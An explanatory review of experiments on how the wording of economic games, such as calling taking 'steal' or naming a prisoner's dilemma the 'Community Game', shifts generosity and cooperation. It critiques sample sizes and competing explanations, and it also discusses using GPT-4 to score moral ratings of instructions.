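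Recipients might prefer the word "steal" for reasons other than strategy. To test this, in the third study 177 people chose between the same two words, some as recipients and others as dictators. Half of the recipients chose "steal", compared with 30.5% of the dictators. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales use the difference of about 20 percentage points to estimate the share of recipients who chose the word strategically. With this sample, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 34 points.

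These studies show that some people can anticipate that "steal" will make dictators more generous, and try to use this effect. They don't provide new evidence of the effect itself, because the researchers calculated the recipients' payments in the first two studies from the 2019 choices. This strategy might fail if dictators knew who had chosen the wording, since a dictator who felt manipulated could keep the money.

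## Wording experiments in the prisoner's dilemma

Experimenters have renamed the prisoner's dilemma itself, its two actions and its four outcomes. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, describe an early experiment by Eiser and Bhavnani (1974). Players who were told that the game represented "international negotiations" cooperated more than those who were told that it represented "economic bargaining".

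### The name of the game

In the best-known experiment, by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), Stanford students and Israeli pilots played a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". According to *Paper - The name of the game* (2012), a reader's blog summary, first-round cooperation in both samples was at least 30 to 40 percentage points higher under the "Community" name. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2023), a review of such experiments, lists a gap of 34.6 points with 48 participants.

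The researchers also asked dormitory assistants who knew the students, and flight instructors who knew the pilots, to predict each player's first choice under one name and then under the other. Their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. The assistants and instructors also expected the name to shift cooperation by only 15 to 20 percentage points, about half the actual difference.

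Both findings are imprecise. With 24 players per name, the margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 27 points, so the true gap could be below 10 points or above 60. Comparing 24 people with cooperative reputations to 24 with uncooperative ones has a similar margin and could easily miss a 20-point difference, so the ratings may have had some predictive value. Even a good judge of character would struggle to predict a single choice, because it is noisy.

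Players also faced the same partner for seven rounds, and the game's name may have affected whether they expected early cooperation to be reciprocated. *Watch Your Language*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a chapter on workplace cultures cites the experiment as evidence that organizations can nurture interdependence by choosing their words carefully. Nobody in the experiment worked together, though, and seven rounds are short compared with a job.

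### Replications with smaller gaps

Later experiments used a single round. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) found 18.5 points more cooperation in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game". The whole experiment had 448 participants. *Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, 2020) compared "community" with "stock exchange" and found a gap of 10.7 points when players had to choose between cooperating and defecting. When players could cooperate partially, the name made no clear difference.

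Bernold and colleagues list 204 participants for the 10.7-point gap, but a gap of that size would not be statistically significant with so few people if about half of them cooperated. Columbus and colleagues report 1,615 participants across their two studies, so the first study probably had more than 204.

De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) found a gap in the opposite direction, with cooperation 8.9 points lower under "Community" than under "Banker". With only 52 participants, the margin of error was about 27 points, so the result is compatible with a true gap of 10 or even 18 points in favour of "Community".

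The first experiment probably overestimated the effect, since with 48 participants only a gap of about 28 points or more would have been significant. But the true gap may also vary with the number of rounds, the country and the exact names.

As in the dictator game, wording may mainly sway people who would choose something in between if they could. The two studies differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

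### The same names in larger groups

Bernold and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 188 participants in Zurich played a public goods game in groups of four. Each participant could contribute up to 20 points, and the researchers multiplied the total by 1.6. The instructions called the game the "Community Game", the "Wall Street Game", the "Environment Game" or the "Game". Participants had to enter the name on the computer before playing, so they had at least noticed it.

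In a single round, the name made no significant difference. People contributed an average of 11.2 points under "Community", 11.5 under "Wall Street" and 10.5 under the plain name. The same people then played ten more rounds, with new groups and feedback each time. First-round contributions were again similar, but those under "Wall Street" fell from 10.5 points to 4.6 by the last round. Over all ten rounds, contributions averaged 11.2 points under "Community" and 7.4 under "Wall Street".

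The reported p-value of 0.001 overstates how certain that last difference is, because participants reacted to what others in their session had done, and there were only two sessions per name. A few stingy players in one "Wall Street" session could have lowered everyone's contributions. At most, the experiment suggests that a name can matter more once people see how others behave.

Other public goods experiments have found small or inconsistent effects, and a word's meaning may vary even within one language. Eriksson and Strimling describe a study by Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2011) that called the game either a "community experiment" or just an "experiment". Contributions under the "community" name were higher in Switzerland but lower in Germany. The researchers suggested that, for historical reasons, *Gemeinschaft*, the German word for community, has good associations in Switzerland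 and bad ones in Germany. This is plausible, but the review by Bernold and colleagues lists the study's result as not significant.

Cooperative words may have little effect unless they describe the game. Kay and Ross (2003) had 56 people unscramble sentences containing cooperative or competitive words before they considered a prisoner's dilemma. The words appeared to change how people saw the game and what they intended to do. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin repeated the experiment with 346 Argentine students in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). They found no effect on which names the students thought suited the game, what they expected others to do or what they intended to do themselves. The replication used some reconstructed materials because the originals were no longer available. The choices in both studies were hypothetical.

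### Naming the actions and outcomes

An outcome label is a name for a result, such as "sucker's payoff" for S. Zhong, Loewenstein and Murnighan (2007), in *Speaking the Same Language*, gave some players researchers' terms for the game, the choices and the outcomes, and gave others no labels. Players with labels cooperated significantly more.

In one of these experiments, the game was called either the "trust game" or the "cutthroat game", and most participants said they had paid no attention to the labels. If they were right, the labels influenced people who hardly noticed them, though people are often poor judges of what influenced them. Because the game, the choices and the outcomes were all labelled together, comparing this version with the unlabelled one cannot show which labels raised cooperation.

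Labels for actions can also reduce cooperation. Mack and Knight (1972) found less cooperation when the options were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labeled with letters. They suggested that the words helped players understand the payoffs and therefore see that defecting paid more. If some people cooperate by mistake, a clearer label could lower cooperation even if it also makes cooperating seem more admirable.

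In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) changed only the names of the actions, from "A" and "B" to "I cooperate" and "I cheat". Two cooperators earned 10 cents each, two defectors earned nothing, a lone defector earned 20 cents and a lone cooperator lost 10. Adding 10 cents to every payoff gives the dilemma that Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues used, in which each player either keeps 10 cents or gives it to the other player, who receives double.

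The rest of the procedure was quite different from theirs. Each participant played 20 rounds, each with a new partner whose photograph appeared on the screen. The partners were computer programs, half of which cooperated, but participants learned this only at the end. After each round, a participant could pay between 1 and 9 cents to take ten times as much from the partner.

In the first experiment, with 98 participants, only the participants could punish. The labels had no clear effect on cooperation (p = 0.51). In the second, with 93 participants, the partners also punished anyone who cheated a cooperator, and the moral labels raised cooperation (p < 0.001).

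The gaps can be estimated from the published test statistics. For two groups of equal size with cooperation rates near 50%, the effect size *w* roughly equals the difference between the rates. The estimated gap is less than 2 percentage points in the first experiment and about 8 in the second.

Mieth and colleagues suggest that moral labels affect cooperation mainly when people fear punishment. But punishment also changed the incentives. A partner who had been cheated took between 10 and 90 cents from the participant. If every amount was equally likely, the average punishment was 50 cents, so a participant who cheated lost 30 cents on average instead of gaining 20. Cooperating with the same partner earned 10 cents.

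For a player who expected to be punished, cheating therefore no longer always earned more than cooperating, so the second game was not a prisoner's dilemma. Even a purely selfish player could have cooperated, and the wording "I cheat" may only have made her expect partners to retaliate.

The 8-point gap is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treats 1,860 choices by 93 people as if they were independent. With 20 choices per person and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of

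1 + 19ρ

The result is no longer significant at the 5% level if the correlation ρ exceeds about 0.12. A correlation that large would not be surprising, because a third of the students in the experiment by Gächter and colleagues made the same choice in all eight games.

The labels had a more consistent effect on punishment. In both experiments, participants were more likely to punish a defector when the labels were "I cooperate" and "I cheat", whether they had cooperated or defected themselves. They already knew what their partner had chosen, so the labels must have changed something other than what they expected the partner to do. The labels seem to have made the same loss of 10 cents look more like a wrong.

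### What players read into "A" and "B"

Letters can influence choices too. In the one-game experiment by Gächter and colleagues, "A" had a 31-point advantage over "B". If "A" always meant cooperating in the neutral version of a study, its position in the alphabet might raise cooperation and hide the effect of a moral label.

Even if researchers randomly assign the letters, players may imagine a situation of their own. Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, tested this with 809 American online workers, who each played one prisoner's dilemma. One version used neutral language. In the others, players read that they were on a team, that they could jointly protect themselves against losses, or that they were competing by setting prices in a market. Cooperating cost a player either 8 or 16 cents and gave the partner 20. The cooperation rates below come from the published regression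 coefficients.

| Description | Cooperating costs 8 cents | Cooperating costs 16 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| Team | 73% | 48% |
| Joint protection | 77% | 39% |
| Price competition | 57% | 39% |

Players cooperated about as often with the neutral description as with the team description, but much less often with the competitive one. Engel and Rand conclude that people who read neutral instructions imagine a cooperative situation by default.

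However, the same rates could arise if players imagined nothing in particular and the mention of a team had no effect on them. Engel and Rand accept that a stronger cooperative description might have raised cooperation above the neutral rate. The rates were also only roughly the same, since cooperation averaged over the two costs was about 3.5 points lower with the team description, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

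The joint protection version fits their conclusion less well. It also describes a common effort, but it lowered cooperation by 15 points when cooperating cost 16 cents. Engel and Rand suggest that mentioning losses made players more sensitive to the lower cooperation they could expect from others.

Misunderstanding may also have raised cooperation under the neutral description. About 39% of participants answered at least one question about the payoffs incorrectly, and their odds of cooperating were almost twice as high as those of other participants. The competitive description still lowered cooperation when the researchers excluded these participants.

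Eriksson and Strimling described an unlabelled public goods game to 193 online workers and asked how much of 100 units they would contribute if they were playing. When then asked about two specific situations, 61% said that the game clearly resembled teamwork and 24% that it resembled paying taxes. People could choose both or neither.

Those who saw teamwork in the game said they would contribute 56 units on average, compared with 45 among those who did not. In a second study, 90 other people read about the same game with a name attached. They offered an average of 57 units in "The Teamwork Game" and 41 in "The Paying Taxes Game". The average without a name was about 52, closer to the teamwork average than to the taxes average, as Engel and Rand would predict.

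People may have mentioned teamwork because they had just made a generous offer, rather than the other way round. Yamagishi and colleagues (2013), whose study Eriksson and Strimling cite, found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, but they too asked about associations after people had played.

Eriksson and Strimling then ran a version with a 10% chance of real payment and measured some participants' associations before the decision. The gap between the two names shrank from 16 units to 8.7 and was just short of statistical significance, according to the review by Bernold and colleagues. The review gives a sample of 528, but only one of the three randomly assigned conditions used the names, so the comparison probably involves about 180 people.

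In the ten-round game in Zurich, by contrast, contributions under the plain name averaged 8.3 points, closer to the 7.4 under "Wall Street" than to the 11.2 under "Community". The effect of a neutral description evidently does not have a fixed place between the effects of cooperative and competitive ones. It may depend on the rules, the players and what they have seen others do.

### Which words made the difference?

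The table compares the prisoner's dilemma experiments that allow an estimate in percentage points. A positive number means more cooperation with the first wording.

| Experiment | Wordings compared | What changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues, seven rounds | "Community" and "Wall Street" | Name of the game | +34.6 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, one round | "Community" and "Stock Market" | Name of the game | +18.5 |
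| Columbus and colleagues, one round | "Community" and "stock exchange" | Name of the game | +10.7 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, one round | "Community" and "Banker" | Name of the game | −8.9 |
| Mieth and colleagues, partners cannot punish | "I cooperate"/"I cheat" and "A"/"B" | Both action labels | Under 2 either way |
| Mieth and colleagues, partners punish | "I cooperate"/"I cheat" and "A"/"B" | Both action labels | About +8 |
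| Engel and Rand, one round | Team and neutral | The whole description | −1 and −6 |
| Engel and Rand, one round | Price competition and neutral | The whole description | −17 and −15 |

The first four rows come closest to isolating the effect of a word, because only the name differs. But they compare two loaded names, so the gap in cooperation could arise because "Community" encourages cooperation, because "Wall Street" discourages it, or both. A third group with a neutral name would separate these possibilities.

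Engel and Rand had such a group, but they changed the story that players read. A player who believes she is setting prices in a market may think her job is to compete, or even that cooperating would be price-fixing. The 15 to 17 points therefore cannot be attributed to the word "competition".

Mieth and colleagues kept the story the same but replaced both letters with "I cooperate" and "I cheat" at once, so the first label may have attracted people or the second may have put them off. In earlier experiments, the same group had used "I cooperate" and "I do not cooperate". Randomly assigning players to one pair of labels or the other would isolate the effect of the word "cheat".

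None of the experiments in the table used "transfer", the word in Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues' instructions. Their cooperation rate was 35%. If "cooperate" would have raised it to 43%, a difference as large as the one in the second experiment by Mieth and colleagues, a researcher using a one-shot game would need nearly 600 players for each word to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

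## Why words change choices: beliefs about others or the wish to do right

A word can raise cooperation by making a player more confident that her partner will cooperate, or by making cooperation seem more right, whatever her partner does.

Suppose a new label makes transferring in the doubled dilemma worth an extra v cents to a player who dislikes inequality, as if somebody had paid her v cents to do it. She then transfers if her confidence p that her partner will transfer satisfies

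p ≥ (α + 1/3 − v/30) / (α + β)

A player with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.4 transfers her money only if she is at least 93% confident that the other player will transfer too. If v is 3 cents instead of zero, she needs to be only 81% confident. If she is 85% confident under the old label, she keeps her money. She transfers under the new label if the word itself is worth 3 cents to her, or if it is worth nothing to her but raises her confidence to 95%. An experimenter who sees only her choices can't tell which happened.

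To separate the two explanations, researchers have run games in which nobody has to guess what a partner will do. They have also measured, before anyone plays, what people consider right.

### When the partner has already chosen

Ellingsen and colleagues found 18.5 points more cooperation in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game". They also ran a dilemma in which the players moved in turn, so the second player knew the first player's choice before making her own. In this version, the effect of the name disappeared.

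The name should have affected second movers if it changed how much people wanted to cooperate, but not if it only changed what they expected their partner to do, because second movers already knew what their partner had done. Taking turns also reduces the need for a name to coordinate the players' choices. In the doubled dilemma, a first mover who knows her partner will copy her choice gets 20 cents by cooperating and 10 by defecting, so she has a reason to cooperate even without a friendly name.

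Another of their experiments found no support for the idea that people cooperate when the game has a friendly name because defecting would make them look bad.

The result for second movers is good evidence against a large effect on preferences, but a small effect could have gone undetected. In the doubled dilemma, a word worth 3 cents changes a second mover's response to a cooperator only if her β is between about 0.23 and 0.33. If one person in ten has such a β, cooperation with cooperators rises by 10 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require nearly 400 second movers responding to cooperators under each name, and Ellingsen and colleagues had 448 participants in all. They also ran the simultaneous and sequential games as separate experiments, so other differences between the two could have affected the results.

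Beliefs and morals may also be hard to separate. A player may expect more cooperation in the "Community Game" because she thinks the name makes other people want to cooperate, a possibility Ellingsen and colleagues acknowledge. The name could then raise cooperation without changing anyone's preferences, as long as enough people believed that it changed other people's.

*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports a repeated game in which players moved in turn. Players contributed more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community", the reverse of the usual result. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. This fits the belief explanation, but it is weaker evidence than a game in which players don't have to guess what others will do, because people may report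 expectations that justify what they did.

The Zurich experiment with four names measured preferences separately. An earlier draft, *Social framing and cooperation* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2014), reports that participants first made 15 choices about dividing money with a passive stranger. The names "Community" and "Wall Street" made no significant difference to these choices. Surprisingly, participants expected slightly higher contributions in the single-round public goods game under "Wall Street" (11.7 points out of 20) than under "Community" (10.6). That gap deserves little weight because each name had only about 45 participants.

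In the published version, Bernold and colleagues conclude that both preferences and beliefs predict cooperation, and that the game's name can strengthen or weaken the influence of each. The name might therefore change how much a player acts on her expectations, even if those expectations stay the same.

### The same word in two directions

In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019) made the same change to both games. In Cologne, they recruited 106 people for the prisoner's dilemma and 192 for the dictator game, half as dictators and half as recipients. Each person took part in one game under one frame.

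In the dilemma, each player held 100 Talers, a currency that the researchers later exchanged for euros. In the give frame, each player could transfer any part of her money to her partner, and the researchers doubled the transfer. In the take frame, each could transfer any part of her partner's money to herself, and the researchers doubled whatever she left. The possible outcomes were the same in both frames. If both players transfer 30 Talers in the give frame, each keeps 70 and receives 60, for a total of 130. Each also ends with 130 in the take frame if both take 70 and leave 30.

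The instructions used "transfer" in both frames, rather than "give" or "take", and changed only the direction in which the money moved. Average cooperation was still more than twice as high when players transferred money to their partner as when they transferred it to themselves (p < 0.001).

A moral dislike of taking can't explain this, because it should have made people leave more money in the take frame, as dictators do in the pooled experiments. A tendency to do nothing can't explain it either. Transferring nothing meant cooperating fully in the take frame and defecting in the give frame, so that tendency should also have produced more cooperation in the take frame.

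Players cooperated more in the give frame, and they also expected significantly more cooperation there. In both frames, players who expected more cooperation also cooperated more, with correlations above 0.46. But Goerg and colleagues asked about expectations after the decision, and they accept that players may have assumed others were like themselves, so they cannot show that the frame changed expectations first and choices second.

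The dictators started with 200 Talers in the give frame, and the recipients started with them in the take frame. The researchers again doubled any Talers the recipient received or kept. The direction of the transfer did not significantly change how much the recipient got (p = 0.70).

Dictators may care about disappointing the recipient, so Goerg and colleagues asked dictators what they thought recipients expected, and asked recipients what they actually expected. Neither set of answers differed significantly between the frames.

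With only 48 dictators per frame, the experiment had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the gap of 0.26 standard deviations that *Taking games* found in its pooled comparisons. A significant result in one game and an insignificant one in the other don't by themselves show that the games differ, so it is better to compare the two regression estimates directly. If both are in percentages of the endowment, the difference between them is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence that direction matters more in the dilemma is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't matter to dictators.

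The word "transfer" may carry little moral judgement, but it can still describe either giving or taking. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues used the give frame, asking players whether to transfer money to the other participant. Their 35% cooperation rate might have been lower if players had decided whether to transfer the other person's money to themselves. The drop may not have been the same size as in Cologne, because players there could transfer any amount, while players in the earlier experiment could transfer only everything or nothing.

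### Measuring what is right before anyone chooses

Capraro and colleagues argue that economists need utility functions that depend explicitly on the language used to describe the available actions. For a dictator, a simple version is:

U = own money + k × N

Here N measures how right the action seems as described, and k is the amount of money she would give up for one more point of N. Describing the same division of money differently can change N, and so can change her choice.

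One objection is that such a formula can fit any result. Whether dictators give more or less under a new word, a researcher can say that the word raised or lowered the N of giving to match. The formula makes a prediction only if somebody measures N independently of the dictators' choices.

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, similarly complain that economists often invoke social norms only after seeing a puzzling result. They asked 199 people who would not play to read about a dictator game and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then picked one action at random and paid raters $5 or $10 if their rating of it matched the most common one in their session. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought other people would say, rather than their own opinion.

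Some raters read about the standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10. Others read about a version in which both people start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible divisions are the same, but keeping more than half in the second version means taking money from the other person. Krupka and Weber converted the raters' answers to a scale from −1 to 1.

A separate group then played the games for money. Krupka and Weber used this group's choices to estimate how much weight people put on money and on the ratings. Their estimates imply a k of about $2.83. The table shows the value of four divisions to a typical dictator, calculated with this figure.

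| Dictator gets, recipient gets | Rating, dictator starts with $10 | Value | Rating, each starts with $5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | $7.73 | −0.90 | $7.45 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | $6.75 | −0.67 | $6.10 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | $6.40 | −0.09 | $5.75 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | $7.46 | 0.93 | $7.63 |

In the standard game, the formula gives keeping everything a slightly higher value than an even split ($7.73 against $7.46). When both people start with $5, the even split has the higher value ($7.63 against $7.45). Real dictators vary, so the formula predicts that the share choosing each division will change, not that everyone will switch.

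Dictators' choices shifted as the ratings implied. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% split the money evenly in the standard game and 37% did so when both players started with $5. The share who left the recipient between $1 and $4 fell from 46% to 28%, and recipients got $3.11 on average, up from $2.46. Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to these choices but collected the ratings from other people, so the formula could have failed to fit the choices.

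The same method helps explain why some people share when they have to play but leave the game when they can. Raters scored keeping all $10 at −0.80, but scored leaving with $10 before the recipient heard about the game at −0.07. At a k of $2.83, leaving is worth $9.80 to a typical dictator, more than any division in the table.

Krupka and Weber describe the weight people put on norms as fairly constant across experiments. Moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one was worth $5.66 in their data and $5.68 in the exit experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, but only $2.67 in List's experiment. Measuring N beforehand makes the formula much less flexible, but a researcher who applies it to a new experiment still has to guess k.

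Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the norms did not depend on the rater's role. This suggests that raters did not bend their answers to suit themselves, for instance by judging selfishness more kindly if they expected to be dictators.

A person's own view of what is right may differ from what she thinks others approve of. Capraro and Vanzo's raters gave their own moral judgement of the six words, while Krupka and Weber's raters tried to match other people's ratings. Capraro cites experiments by Bašić and Verrina (2021) in which people's own standards explained anonymous choices, including those in the dictator game, better than perceived social approval did. When others could see the choices, the two seemed to matter about equally.

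Krupka and Weber changed who held the money at the start as well as the description, so their result is not about words alone.

### Naming an option fair or generous

Valerio Capraro and David Rand (2018) came closer to changing only the words. In their trade-off game, one person chooses between two divisions of money among herself and two others. One gives all three the same amount, while the other is unequal but has a larger total. When the experimenters called the larger total "more generous" and the equal division "less generous", people became more likely to choose the larger total. Calling the equal division "more fair" made people more likely to choose it. In another version, most people chose whichever option the experimenters called the "nice thing to do".

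The other two people make no decisions, so the chooser has nothing to predict. A fixed preference for equality or for a larger total can't explain why choices changed with the wording either, since the same two divisions were available each time. The chooser may want to do whatever seems right and use the words to work out what that is. But calling an option "the nice thing to do" comes close to recommending it, and some participants may have chosen it to please the experimenter.

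Capraro and Rand also tested whether people follow their own standard of what is right or information about what others do. Participants leaned towards their own standard. This supports the moral explanation in a game where other people's choices don't affect the chooser's earnings. In a prisoner's dilemma, what others do would matter more.

Wording also affects people who already know what the other player has done. In the ultimatum game, refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that people refused low offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Capraro and colleagues report that a change in what people saw as morally right explained the difference. The people deciding already knew the offer, so the wording could not have worked by changing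 their beliefs about it.

An experimenter can also keep the labels the same and remind players about morality directly. Capraro, Jagfeld and three co-authors (2019) found that such reminders increased both altruism and cooperation. The increase in altruism is easier to interpret. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may cooperate more because the reminder changes what she wants to do, or because she assumes her partner has read it too. Giving the reminder to only one player, and telling her that her partner hasn't seen it, would help separate these explanations.

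Moral reminders don't always improve behaviour. Capraro cites two studies in which appeals to norms did not make people more honest, and a third in which an appeal to people's own standards may have made them more self-serving. All three studies measured cheating rather than giving.

### Scoring instructions with a language model

Collecting human ratings for every set of instructions is slow. In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro and three co-authors tested whether GPT-4 could supply them. They gave the model the instructions for 61 versions of the dictator game from 12 articles. For each version, they asked it to estimate the average rating that 1,000 people in the country where the experiment took place would give three actions, from 1 ("very negative") to 7 ("very positive"). GPT-4's estimates averaged 2.6 for keeping everything, 5.2 for giving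 half and 5.4 for giving everything.

They combined the three scores into an index of how much better the generous actions sound than the selfish one:

- ΔS = S(half) − S(nothing), if giving everything scores no higher than giving half
- ΔS = [S(half) + S(everything)] / 2 − S(nothing), otherwise

The first line omits the option of giving everything because a dictator has no reason to choose it when giving half sounds at least as good and leaves them with more money.

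The researchers estimated how generosity changed with the index within each article, then pooled the estimates. On average, generosity rose by 0.08 for each point on the index (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13), or about 8 percentage points if they recorded generosity as a proportion. When they changed the question they gave GPT-4, the estimates were 0.08 or 0.09, although two of the three intervals came close to zero.

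The six-word experiment shows how the index works. It had no halfway option, so the index is just the score for giving everything minus the score for keeping everything:

| Word | Index | Chose the generous act |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| Donate | 2.5 | about 12% |
| Give | 3.0 | about 9% |
| Demand | 3.5 | about 15% |
| Take | 3.5 | about 15% |
| Steal | 5.0 | 29.5% |

A straight line fitted to these results rises by about 8.5 percentage points for each point of the index, close to the pooled estimate. The index correctly sets "steal" apart, but "donate" scores lower than "give" and the same as "boost".

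It predicts the result of Kettner and Ceccato's experiment less well. The index is 1.5 in the give frame and 2.0 to 2.5 in the take frame, which implies 4 to 8 points more generosity in the take frame, but Kettner and Ceccato found no significant effect. Comparing only the scores for giving half and giving nothing would have predicted little or no difference, so the prediction depends on how the researchers combine the scores.

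The pooled estimate also has weaknesses. Some articles contributed only three versions of the game, and a line can fit three points almost perfectly by luck, which makes its standard error very small and gives that article too much weight. Some of the versions also differed in more than wording. In one article, for example, a die roll, a quiz or seniority determined the roles, depending on the version. A link between GPT-4's scores and giving in such an article may reflect people's views about who deserves the money rather than their response to a word.

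GPT-4's training text may have described these experiments, so a stronger test would be to publish the scores for new instructions before anyone plays the game.

In one experiment by Dreber and colleagues, the instructions used either "give" or "transfer". The index is 3.5 for "give" and 3.25 for "transfer", which implies a difference of about 2 percentage points. Dreber and colleagues found no significant effect of the action labels, so the two words may be close to interchangeable in an ordinary dictator game. The index can't be used to tell whether the same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, because it leaves out what players expect of each other.

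Later work has simulated the participants instead of scoring the instructions. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, gave language models detailed life stories and had them play dictator games from earlier studies of American partisans. In the later of two human studies, Democrats favoured fellow Democrats nearly four times as much as in the earlier one, and some simulated groups showed a similar increase. The two studies differed in date and participants as well as instructions, so reproducing the increase doesn't show that a model can predict the effect of wording.

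Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call the GPT-4 result a promising step but say that well-developed theoretical models of wording effects are missing.

### Different explanations in different games

The evidence supports both explanations. Beliefs about the partner best explain why renaming the prisoner's dilemma or changing the direction of the transfer affected cooperation. Similar changes had no clear effect on dictators or on players who already knew their partner's choice.

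A wish to do what is right, or at least to avoid doing something that sounds wrong, fits three results that beliefs about others can't explain. Dictators were more generous when the selfish act was called "steal". The words "fair" and "generous" changed choices in the trade-off game. Players in the experiment by Mieth and colleagues punished known defectors more often when the label was "I cheat".

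However, researchers have mostly tested mild wording changes in the prisoner's dilemma and strongly loaded words in games where only one player decides. The difference in results may therefore depend as much on the strength of the words as on the game. Goerg and colleagues made the same change in both games, but it was mild. A word as harsh as "steal" might change what players in the dilemma want to do as well as what they expect the other player to do.

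A prisoner's dilemma in which one player chooses after seeing the other's choice could test this. Researchers would randomly assign pairs to the labels "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or to two neutral labels, then compare second movers whose partners had cooperated. If the moral labels made these players more likely to cooperate, beliefs about what their partners would do could not be the reason, because they already knew their partners' choices.
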